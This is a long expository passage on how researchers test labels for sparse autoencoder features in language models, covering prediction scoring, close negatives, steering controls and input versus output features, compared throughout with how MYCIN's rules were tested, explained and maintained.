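Precision alone can't separate "pet" from "dog", and recall alone can't separate "pet" from "animal".

Current scoring methods grew out of work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. They had GPT-4 write an explanation of a neuron in GPT-2, an older model. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted activations *c* and the real ones *a*:

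score = average of (*a*<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>a</sub>)(*c*<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>c</sub>) / (σ<sub>a</sub>σ<sub>c</sub>)

Here μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron, and 0 means they have no linear relationship to it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scoring methods that take less compute. Judges now often give a single answer for a whole passage instead of a number for every token.

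In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), for example, the judge sees a label and eight 128-token passages, and lists the passages that should activate the feature. The average covers all 1,000 sampled features, including those whose labels matched none of the activating passages. Leaving those features out would make the labels look better than they are.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two language models, each of which writes labels and tests the other's. This avoids a problem in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, where the grader had also written the automatic labels. The writer sees up to ten of a feature's strongest activations and five from each quarter of its range. The tester sees passages from different articles, up to 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. A harder test replaces the random passages with ones that activate a similar feature.

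### A dog feature labelled "animals"

An example shows why the harder test is useful. Suppose that a feature responds only to dogs, but someone has labelled it "animals". The judge sees 50 texts about dogs and 50 random texts that don't activate the feature, two of which are about other animals. The judge correctly picks all the dog texts and rejects 48 of the random ones, but wrongly picks the two about other animals, so the label scores 98%.

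If the researchers replace the random texts with 50 texts about cats, the judge picks all 100 texts and the label scores 50%.

| | 50 dog texts and 50 random texts | 50 dog texts and 50 cat texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the judge picks | 52 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 50% |
| Precision | 96% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |

The correct label, "dogs", would score 100% on both tests, so it would beat "animals" by only two points on the first, a difference that a few careless answers could hide. The precision of "animals" would be below 96% in ordinary text, because far fewer than half of all texts are about dogs.

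The cat texts don't expose every mistake. If the feature responded to the word "dog" but not to "spaniel" or "puppy", the label "dogs" would be too broad, and only texts about dogs that don't contain the word "dog" could reveal the problem.

### Finding close negatives

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, developed a way to automatically find close negatives, which are sentences similar to the ones that activate a feature but that don't activate it. They found that existing labels tend to be too broad and that this kind of test exposes biases in existing methods. They also improved the labels by writing them in a structured format and refining them in several rounds.

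These close negatives are chosen from the feature's activations, whereas the recipe with a secret ingredient was chosen to challenge the label "deception". The two kinds of example reveal opposite mistakes, because the recipe lowers recall and sentences like the cat texts lower precision.

Another way to test precision is to write new texts from the label and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from this label did not activate the feature, which turned out to concern Dart, a programming language. Another feature was labelled as third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

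Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests with generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow. If the first feature also responded to a second programming language, texts about Dart would still activate it, and nobody would notice that the label omits the second language.

A language model can also look for counterexamples to a specific label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for features that researchers had associated with reasoning. They suspected that these features might respond to superficial cues that often accompany reasoning. Their method also inserts individual tokens into text to test whether those tokens are enough to activate the feature.

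A label can pass all these tests and still fit more than one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Some of this sharing is harmless, since the features came from two models and many layers, and several of them may respond to plural nouns. But someone who reads that a model "uses a plural noun feature" can't tell which feature that means, or whether another feature with the same label behaves differently.

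McCann proposes scoring labels on pairs of similar features. Each comparison uses two texts, one that activates only the first feature and one that activates only the second. The judge sees the first feature's label and should rate the first text as the better match. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%, the same as guessing. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, the test would take about 32 times as much compute as an ordinary one. McCann has not yet run the test with a language model as the judge.

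### Using close negatives to write labels

Close negatives can also help before anyone has chosen a label. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) tested this on image models in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. The images that most strongly activated one feature almost all contained spiders, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". For each of these images, the researchers found the most similar image on which the feature was less active than average. These similar images contained spiders and insects but no cobwebs, which led to the label "spider web". In a similar case, a neuron that responded to cartons looked like a cat neuron because cats often sit in cartons.

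The method uses the two sets of images twice. First, a model that can describe pictures receives both sets and generates candidate labels for what appears only in the activating set. The 600 labels generated for 200 features included an average of 529 distinct ones, compared with 390 when the model received only the activating images.

The second step chooses among the candidate labels. It represents each image as a list of numbers, φ(*x*), and removes some of what an activating image *x*⁺ has in common with its close negative *x*⁻:

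*v* = φ(*x*⁺) − γ ⟨φ(*x*⁺), φ(*x*⁻)⟩ φ(*x*⁻)

The angle brackets denote the similarity between the two images. γ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how much to remove. The method averages the results over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label that best matches the average.

To evaluate the labels, the researchers generated new images from them and measured how strongly the images activated the features. With γ at 1, the activations were on average 14.02% higher than with labels from an older method called SemanticLens, 10.62% higher than with Linear Explanations and 6.00% higher than with CLIP-Dissect. But Linear Explanations did best on a measure that correlated labels with activations across real images. Both results can hold because images generated from a narrow label can activate a feature strongly even if the label omits other things the feature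 responds to.

Too much contrast can produce a wrong label. The close negatives for one elephant feature showed other animals from the same habitat. Removing what they had in common with elephants also removed most of the information about animals, and the method chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. At half strength (γ = 0.5), it chose "African elephant". The full-strength version also did badly on 64 features of a model for diagnosing skin lesions, where the activating images and their close negatives were extremely similar. The half-strength version did better, and it had the highest correlation of any method when the candidate labels were based on both sets of images.

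Text labellers could use pairs in the same way. For feature 11,402, each pair might contain two lies, only one of which activates the feature.

### The same sentence in other languages and scripts

Close negatives change the meaning of a text but keep it otherwise similar. Researchers can also keep the meaning and change the form, as Karne (2026) did in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one into the other without losing any information.

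Karne ran 300 sentences through the open model Gemma-3-27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. For each sentence, Karne selected the features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, which have only their meaning in common. A language model then removed features whose labels described a text's form instead of its content. If a remaining label is accurate, its feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature was inactive.

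| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for reworded English. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. The gap between the alphabets was almost the same for labels written by two language models, which suggests that it comes from the features and not from one labeller's style.

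Karne thinks the features may work best on the forms of text the model saw most often in training. In a large public collection of web text, roughly 40 to 45% of pages are in English, 6 to 7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian.

The comparison with English and Russian exaggerates the problem, because Karne chose features that were already active on those languages. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this flaw. But Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so some of the missing features may have been active earlier in the sentence. Related features could also have been active in their place.

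These are failures of the label's precision, since the Cyrillic sentence fits "Olympic athletes" but doesn't activate the feature. If a "deception" feature had the same problem, an auditor who used it as an alarm would miss lies. A prediction test that used only English texts could not reveal the problem.

### Checking the measures

The result of a prediction test also depends on how researchers turn the judge's answers into a score. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for scoring measures. Both start with a correct label and a list of the inputs it covers. The missing labels test randomly removes half of those inputs from the list, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A sensible measure should give a lower score in both cases.

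They applied the tests to 18 measures, using neurons from image and language models as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the overlap measure from the pets example, and F1, which combines precision and recall:

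F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives results for some common measures on the real neurons. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
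| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half strongest activations and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Most failures occurred because concepts are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 10 texts out of 10,000, and a label covers those 10 and another 10 that don't activate the feature. The label's accuracy is 99.9%, but its precision is only 50% and its F1 is 67%.

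The last row of the table uses the same kind of sample as Bills and colleagues (2023). Correlation passes both tests when researchers sample inputs uniformly, but fails when half the sample comes from the strongest activations. The score then behaves more like recall, which doesn't penalise a label for being too broad. Uniform sampling is expensive for rare features, so the crowd-worker study used weighted sampling.

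Scores can also vary by chance. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two of SAEBench's measures failed several checks. When Chanin repeated the others on the same autoencoder with a different random seed, the scores varied more than researchers had assumed. SAEBench evaluates autoencoders rather than individual labels, but researchers who compare labels could check for the same problem by repeating the test with new samples of text.

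Oikarinen and colleagues describe their two tests as a minimum requirement, and a measure that passes them can still give a misleading score on badly chosen texts. In the dog example, the label "animals" has an F1 of 98% with random texts and 67% with cat texts.

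## Changing a rule or a unit and watching the result

Prediction tests can't show whether a model uses a feature as its label suggests. Even if feature 11,402 activated on every lie in a test set and on nothing else, other features might determine when the model warns a user, and 11,402 might only be correlated with them. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Builders of expert systems tested rules the same way. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes two such experiments on MYCIN.

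### Rounding MYCIN's certainty factors

Most of MYCIN's about 500 rules had a certainty factor, and many of these numbers were little more than a specialist's estimate. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a 1979 test by Clancey and Greg Cooper of how much the numbers mattered. They rounded every factor to a coarser scale and reran the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation. With five intervals, for instance, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

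| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with no change | Cases where only the organisms changed | Cases where the organisms and the treatment changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

MYCIN prescribed the same treatment in at least nine of the ten cases until the scale had only two intervals. According to the chapter, MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the program seldom combined many numbers. Treatment changed less than the list of organisms because one drug can treat many organisms.

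Apart from complete certainty, the most common factors were 0.2 and 0.8. The first four scales keep 0.2 weak and 0.8 strong, but the coarsest, with two intervals, rounds 0.2 to 0 and 0.8 to 1. It therefore discards weak evidence and treats strong evidence as proof. MYCIN evidently needed to distinguish weak evidence from strong, and *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that experts needed no more than four or five degrees of strength.

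Victor Yu, who developed the meningitis rules, had rejected the idea that the numbers hardly mattered. MYCIN ignored a condition unless its certainty was above 0.2, and Yu gave some rules factors as low as 0.05 so that several weak findings could together pass the threshold. Rounding to five intervals leaves 0.2 and 0.8 unchanged but turns 0.05 into 0, which may be why three lists of organisms changed.

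The experiment suggests that the content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers, but Clancey and Cooper changed only the numbers. To compare the two directly, they would also have had to delete or alter the rules' conditions. Even those changes might have had little effect, because MYCIN often had several lines of reasoning to the same conclusion and could be right when a few rules were wrong or missing. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that a rule is correct, or that the program isn't using it.

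### Tracing a mistake with TEIRESIAS

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts find and repair faults in MYCIN's rules. In the printed session, Davis plays the expert. MYCIN has attributed a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*, and the expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing.

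1. TEIRESIAS shows the rule that led to *Pseudomonas*, RULE184. One of its conditions is that the organism's category is unknown.
2. The expert accepts the rule but says that MYCIN should have known the category, which is Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.
3. TEIRESIAS shows two rules that could have reached that conclusion, and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert approves both and says that a rule is missing.
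4. The expert types a new rule, RULE383, based on the type of infection and the site of the sample. TEIRESIAS points out that similar rules usually mention where the organism entered the body, and adds the gastrointestinal tract with the expert's consent.
5. TEIRESIAS reruns the case, and MYCIN now lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

One new rule corrected three mistakes. Once MYCIN knew the category, RULE184 no longer applied, and another rule that depended on the category did.

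The repair was easier than most would be, because Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule. TEIRESIAS also took the new rule's condition about the gastrointestinal tract from this patient's record, so the condition was sure to hold in the rerun but might be too narrow for other patients. Rerunning one case also can't show whether a new rule harms the results on other cases. To check that, MYCIN's builders reran old cases, and *Knowledge Engineering* says they could rerun a whole library overnight. The specialists never routinely used the whole of TEIRESIAS.

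### Three ways to change a feature

Researchers can't read a feature's conditions as the expert read RULE184, but they can change its value while the model runs. Let *x* be the activations at one layer, *f*<sub>i</sub> the feature's current value and *d*<sub>i</sub> its direction in the decoder. To give the feature a new value *v*, they replace *x* with:

*x′* = *x* + (*v* − *f*<sub>i</sub>)*d*<sub>i</sub>

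*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used an equivalent method, which preserves the part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers who discard that part need a baseline that encodes and decodes *x* without editing it, as in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). Otherwise they could mistake the autoencoder's errors for effects of the feature.

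The choice of *v* determines what they can learn, as these tests of feature 11,402 show.

| Change | New value *v* | Possible test | What a positive result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing (ablation) | 0 | Does the model stop warning users about a scam? | The model needs the feature for that warning |
| Amplifying (steering) | Higher than before | Does a neutral story become a story about deceit? | The feature can produce that effect in this context |
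| Swapping (patching) | The value from another text | Does the model treat an honest offer as a scam if the feature has its value from a matching scam? | The feature helps explain why the model treats the two texts differently |

Removing, amplifying and swapping can each give misleading results. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that removing one feature understates its role when others carry the same information, much as overlapping rules in MYCIN could hide the effect of removing one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that amplifying a feature may bypass the earlier computation that would normally activate it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping activated dormant pathways instead of restoring the model's usual computation.

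### Controls

Almost any strong change to a model's activations will alter the text it generates, so researchers need to compare a feature's effect with the effects of other features. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) amplified each feature and two random ones. They adjusted the strengths so that all three changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount. A language model then read the label and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that the labelled feature had produced. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

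Suppressing a feature should also have the opposite effect to amplifying it. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a judge preferred the altered responses about 63% of the time when researchers amplified features associated with helpful answers or suppressed those associated with harmful answers, and about 35% of the time when they did the reverse. With another type of autoencoder, amplifying the "helpful" features produced the preferred response only 26% of the time. A mistake in the test can hide an effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that its first steering test pushed a feature in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero.

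Side effects need a separate check. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing all three made the model produce placeholder text on unrelated tasks, but suppressing only one at the same strength did not. A researcher who tested only the intended task might have mistaken this general damage for evidence that the features had a specific role. Jørgensen and Hansen checked for such damage by giving each steered text separate scores from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero.

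### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished input features, which mainly track patterns in the model's input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on its output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that are on this list. Its output score measures how much more likely a token on the list becomes when they amplify the feature after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

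Few of the 6,800 features sampled from two Gemma 2 models had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features were most common in the first half of each model, and output features were most common in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both.

One feature activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to continue "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess.

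The distinction helped Arad and colleagues choose features for steering. On the AxBench benchmark, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they seem to be comparing with lower scores that AxBench's developers had published. Simply asking the model to include the concept scored above 1.

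Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote labels using both the passages that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes. One of their features activates mainly on passages about business and finance but promotes words about war. Neither fact gives a good label alone, but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars. For one group of Gemma features, the judge matched labels based on activating passages to the right steered texts 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels based on promoted tokens. The labels based on promoted tokens were usually worse at predicting what activates a feature. Combining the evidence generally improved both results.

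They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes part of a fuller meaning | 23% |
| The output label is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

A two-part label, such as "activates on lies, promotes warnings" for feature 11,402, would be more like a MYCIN rule. It would give an auditor a very different impression from the label "deception".

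### Do well-scored labels predict the effects of steering?

Recent results suggest that a unit's activations are a poor guide to the effect of changing it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found almost no rank correlation (−0.069) between the interpretability scores of whole autoencoders and how much their steering improved after researchers selected the best features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour were not the best set for steering towards it.

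*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined a coefficient used to discover features. For the features with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the effect of steering. It had the wrong sign for 21 to 50% of these features, depending on the test. At 50%, the sign is no better than chance at predicting whether a feature will promote or suppress a behaviour.

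Jørgensen and Hansen got a more encouraging result with a different kind of label. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users add tags such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if it was active on most posts with that tag and few others. They then amplified the feature and had a language model judge whether the resulting text included the tagged concept. It often did, even when they had selected features only by this match. When they also filtered features by output score, their method came close to the performance of LoRA, a common way of retraining a model, but not to that of prompting.

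The type of concept may explain part of the difference. People use much the same words to ask and answer questions about baseball, so a feature for the topic could plausibly serve both purposes. Recognising a lie and telling one are less alike. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* cites a related case where the direction that detected made-up entities could differ from the one that made a model refuse to answer.

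A small experiment that one person posted on a forum in 2026 raised a more basic doubt about whether labels predict activations at all. For 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, the experimenter compared labels based on activating passages with labels based on natural language autoencoder descriptions. All scored close to chance at predicting activations. But the labels came from each feature's five strongest examples, and the test used the next ten, which often looked unrelated. Other studies have reported much higher scores, so a flaw in this test is at least as likely as a general failure of labels.

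The experimenter responded by proposing four classes of feature:

- input features, which people can label from the text up to the point of activation;
- output features, which they can label from the text that follows;
- cross features, for which they need both;
- obscure features, which seem to resist any label.

The experimenter had not yet tested this preliminary idea. The proposed sorting method also relies on similarities between passages. It might show that feature 11,402 tends to activate before warnings, but a researcher would still have to change the feature to learn whether it causes them.

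### Changes that a model would never make by itself

Strong interventions can push a model into states it never enters by itself. At high strength, even Arad and colleagues' successful "hair" feature made the model write "hair" over and over. MYCIN's coarsest scale had a similar problem, because it turned weak evidence into none and strong evidence into certainty, which the specialists never intended.

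Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe features that seemed to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself, judging by the passages that activated them most strongly. Steering with these features instead produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another. They conclude that the original label describes a feature only within one range of activation. But the label could still be right for ordinary use if the new voices appear only at strengths the model never reaches there. Steering with random directions at the same strength would show whether the voice is specific to the feature, but not whether the model ever enters that state in ordinary use.

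Researchers can reduce the problem by first recording a feature's natural range, as *Does the Model Use the Feature?* does, and then reporting how far steering exceeds it. Swapping uses a value from a real text, but that value may never occur alongside the rest of the activations. Small changes are safer but can miss effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), between 2.7% and 46% of features, depending on the model and layer, did not respond sufficiently even at the highest strength tested.

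Large changes can still reveal the direction of an effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compared estimated effects with the results of steering at several strengths. In one set of 756 cases, the signs matched in 753 when the change was two standard deviations and in 712 when it was ten. *Many Are My Names* similarly draws conclusions from the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size.

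Suppose feature 11,402 never goes above 30 in ordinary text. If raising it from 0 to 20 makes the model warn users about honest offers, and removing it when the model reads real scams stops the warnings, an auditor has good evidence that the model uses the feature to decide when to warn. If the warnings appear only at 200, the auditor has found a way to make the model write warnings, but the model may never use it without intervention.

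## Case histories of names that misled later readers

An auditor who has tested feature 11,402 by changing its value knows what it did in one model at one time. Others may later use its label for a different purpose, or apply it to an updated model, without repeating the tests. Similarly, Clancey reused MYCIN's rules for teaching, and their authors kept adding to them.

### Teaching students from MYCIN's rules

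Clancey built his tutoring program, GUIDON, assuming that rules from experts would make sense to students. MYCIN could already explain its questions to a physician, so he expected to do little more than connect those explanations to a tutor. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) describes his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student.

In one printed session, MYCIN prompts the user to enter whether a patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY three times, and each time MYCIN prints the rule that needs the information. The printed rules show that the answer will help determine first whether the patient is immunosuppressed, then whether the patient has received steroids, and finally which organisms are causing the infection. MYCIN can't print the reason steroids should point to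 *E. coli*, because no rule contains it.

Another rule tells MYCIN not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. In 1975 Clancey wrote an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant, but not why the rule was correct. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, fills in the missing steps:

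1. The drug binds to growing bone.
2. The child's permanent teeth turn black.
3. That is an undesirable change to the body.
4. The physician should therefore avoid the drug.

A physician who knows these steps can tell when to break the rule. If an infection might kill the child and tetracycline would stop it, blackened teeth matter less. Neither MYCIN nor a student who has learned only the rule can make that exception.

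Clancey couldn't rely on physicians to supply the missing reasons. They often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that he doubted they were reporting steps they had consciously taken. Some well-known reasons were also false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis.

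### What clause order encoded in the rule about alcoholism

RULE535 links alcoholism to *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. It has five conditions, in this order:

1. The infection that needs treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If they all hold, MYCIN concludes that there is evidence for *Diplococcus* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

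The order of the conditions makes no logical difference. But MYCIN checks them one at a time and prompts the user for any fact it lacks, so the fourth condition stops it from asking whether a six-year-old drinks. Clancey calls such a condition a screening clause. If the fourth condition came last, MYCIN would reach the same conclusions but ask some absurd questions.

A student could easily take the fourth condition, that the patient is over 17, as a medical one and infer that alcoholism leads to this infection only in adults. Clancey gives two medical reasons for the rule: alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and it weakens the body's defences. Neither depends on age. The age condition reflects a social assumption that children are not alcoholics, which Clancey notes is itself uncertain.

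The first and third conditions instead encode a sensible plan for working from general to specific, though the plan isn't written in any rule. MYCIN establishes that the patient has meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial, and only then moves on to particular bacteria.

The order of MYCIN's rules had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried them in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered each rule. In one consultation it asked in turn about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol and whether the patient had caught meningitis in hospital. A student who inferred a diagnostic strategy from that sequence would have been wrong.

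The numbers were ambiguous too. Clancey found that the certainty factors in rules about causes generally combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a reader who took 0.3 as a measure of likelihood alone would misread it.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. His main example is RULE543, which gives *E. coli* and two similar bacteria as possible causes when a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving steroids.

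| Kind of knowledge | What it explains | Example for RULE543 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Why to consider something now | Look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses |
| Structure | How the terms relate to one another | Patients on steroids are compromised hosts, and these bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis |
| Support | Why the rule is correct | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

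The rule contained only the link from steroids to bacteria. MYCIN's knowledge base also lacked other knowledge that a physician would take for granted, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One rule went straight from a low white blood cell count to a list of organisms, without the intermediate concept of leukopenia, the medical name for a low count.

To demonstrate a remedy, Clancey wrote a program that related the 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program removed screening clauses before explaining a rule, so its explanation of RULE535 mentioned the two medical reasons and left out age.

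Clancey could recover the lost knowledge because the people who had written the rules were still available. Reorganising the rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with them. An auditor who inherits the label "deception" may have nobody to consult, especially if a language model wrote it. By analogy with Clancey's third category, a labeller could store some support with each label: the passages they saw, the other labels they considered and the tests that ruled those out.

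### Concept broadening

The meaning of a term could also change while people were still writing rules. Clancey called this concept broadening and gave the example of "significant". MYCIN's builders used the word for an organism that deserved treatment, which they judged by how sick the patient was and whether the laboratory sample was valid, since a blood sample might contain bacteria from the patient's skin. As they added rules, the term came to cover two different things, "evidence of infection" and "noncontaminated cultures".

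Clancey attributes the problem to missing intermediate concepts. A rule's author wants a finding to affect treatment, sees that "significant" already affects it, and writes a rule that concludes "significant". The resulting advice is correct, so nobody notices the problem. If a later author takes "significant" to mean "the patient is infected" and writes a rule on that basis, the new rule could apply to a healthy patient just because the sample was clean.

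Vague rules like these do not necessarily harm the program's performance, so the damage would appear only when someone tried to understand or change them.

### Clancey's second thoughts

Ten years later, Clancey revised several of these ideas in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he wrote that a more accurate title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". With the word "our", he acknowledged that the engineers had helped to create the concepts and had not simply copied them from the physicians.

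He also changed his mind about support. In the earlier article, he treated a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now regarded it as a design rationale, an argument that people construct to improve a model. It should describe what was wrong with the model's previous version, given how people had been using it. People can construct any number of rationales for or against a rule, and these depend on the circumstances.

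Finally, he no longer believed that a better notation could prevent concept broadening. He had come to see broadening as inherent in changing any representation. Both views rest on his experience and later reading. Neither article measures how many of MYCIN's terms broadened.

He wrote that if he could start again, he would show students some cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenge them to find cases in the clinic that would defeat it and to explain why it failed. The same exercise would suit feature labels. A team could ask new auditors to find passages where the label "deception" fails, instead of asking them to learn what it means.

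### Justifications that changed with the context

GARVAN-ES1 was an expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney that interpreted thyroid tests and added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), it was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and its developers maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989.

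Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who worked on the system, argue in *Diabetes expert systems* (1990) that experts never report how they reach a decision. They argue that experts instead justify why the decision is correct, and that these justifications vary markedly with the context. Each justification is accurate and adequate where the expert gives it, but problems arise when an engineer turns it into a rule that applies everywhere.

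An example adapted from Richards shows how this can happen. If a program mistakes a toad for a frog, an expert might point out the toad's short back legs. If it mistakes the same toad for a leopard because of its black spots, the expert might mention that the toad croaks. Both are good answers, but "short back legs" alone would also describe a dachshund.

"Never" is a strong word for a conclusion drawn mainly from one system. The engineers also asked for the expert's reasons after a decision, when Ericsson and Simon would expect people to theorise.

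Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, uses GARVAN-ES1 as evidence that maintenance may never end. The laboratory equipment the system relied on stayed the same throughout the project, but its developers always found another major error to fix or addition to make. Simple rules became long and confusing. Menzies acknowledges that the system's growth also fitted a curve that was slowly levelling off, and the hospital group retired the system before anyone could tell which pattern was right.

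### Rerunning a library of old cases

Compton and Jansen's remedy was to keep "cornerstone cases", the cases that had forced a change in the rules. After every later change, the program's developers would rerun them all to check that the new knowledge had not corrupted the old.

This practice grew into a method called ripple-down rules, which stores each rule with the case that prompted it. Suppose a program has the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog", stored with a frog:

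1. The program meets a toad and calls it a frog.
2. The expert changes the answer to "toad".
3. The program lists the differences between the toad and the stored frog.
4. The expert picks one, such as short back legs.
5. The program adds an exception under the frog rule and stores the toad with it.

The exception applies only to animals that croak, so it does not affect the dachshund. In the method's basic form, nobody edits or deletes an old rule.

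A later version of ripple-down rules allows several conclusions per case, so a new rule may apply to many stored cases. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, describe how the expert narrows the rule. The expert compares the new case with one stored case and picks a condition that distinguishes them. The program drops every stored case that this condition excludes from the comparison, then presents one of those left. They repeat this until the rule no longer applies to any stored case that should have a different conclusion.

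Kang and colleagues tested the method by replacing the human expert with programs that chose conditions using rules learned from data. On three datasets, including one from GARVAN-ES1, the resulting systems made about as many errors as a standard learning program, except when the simulated expert chose at random. But the method was designed to handle experts who change their justifications with the context, and the simulated experts didn't do this because their rules were fixed.

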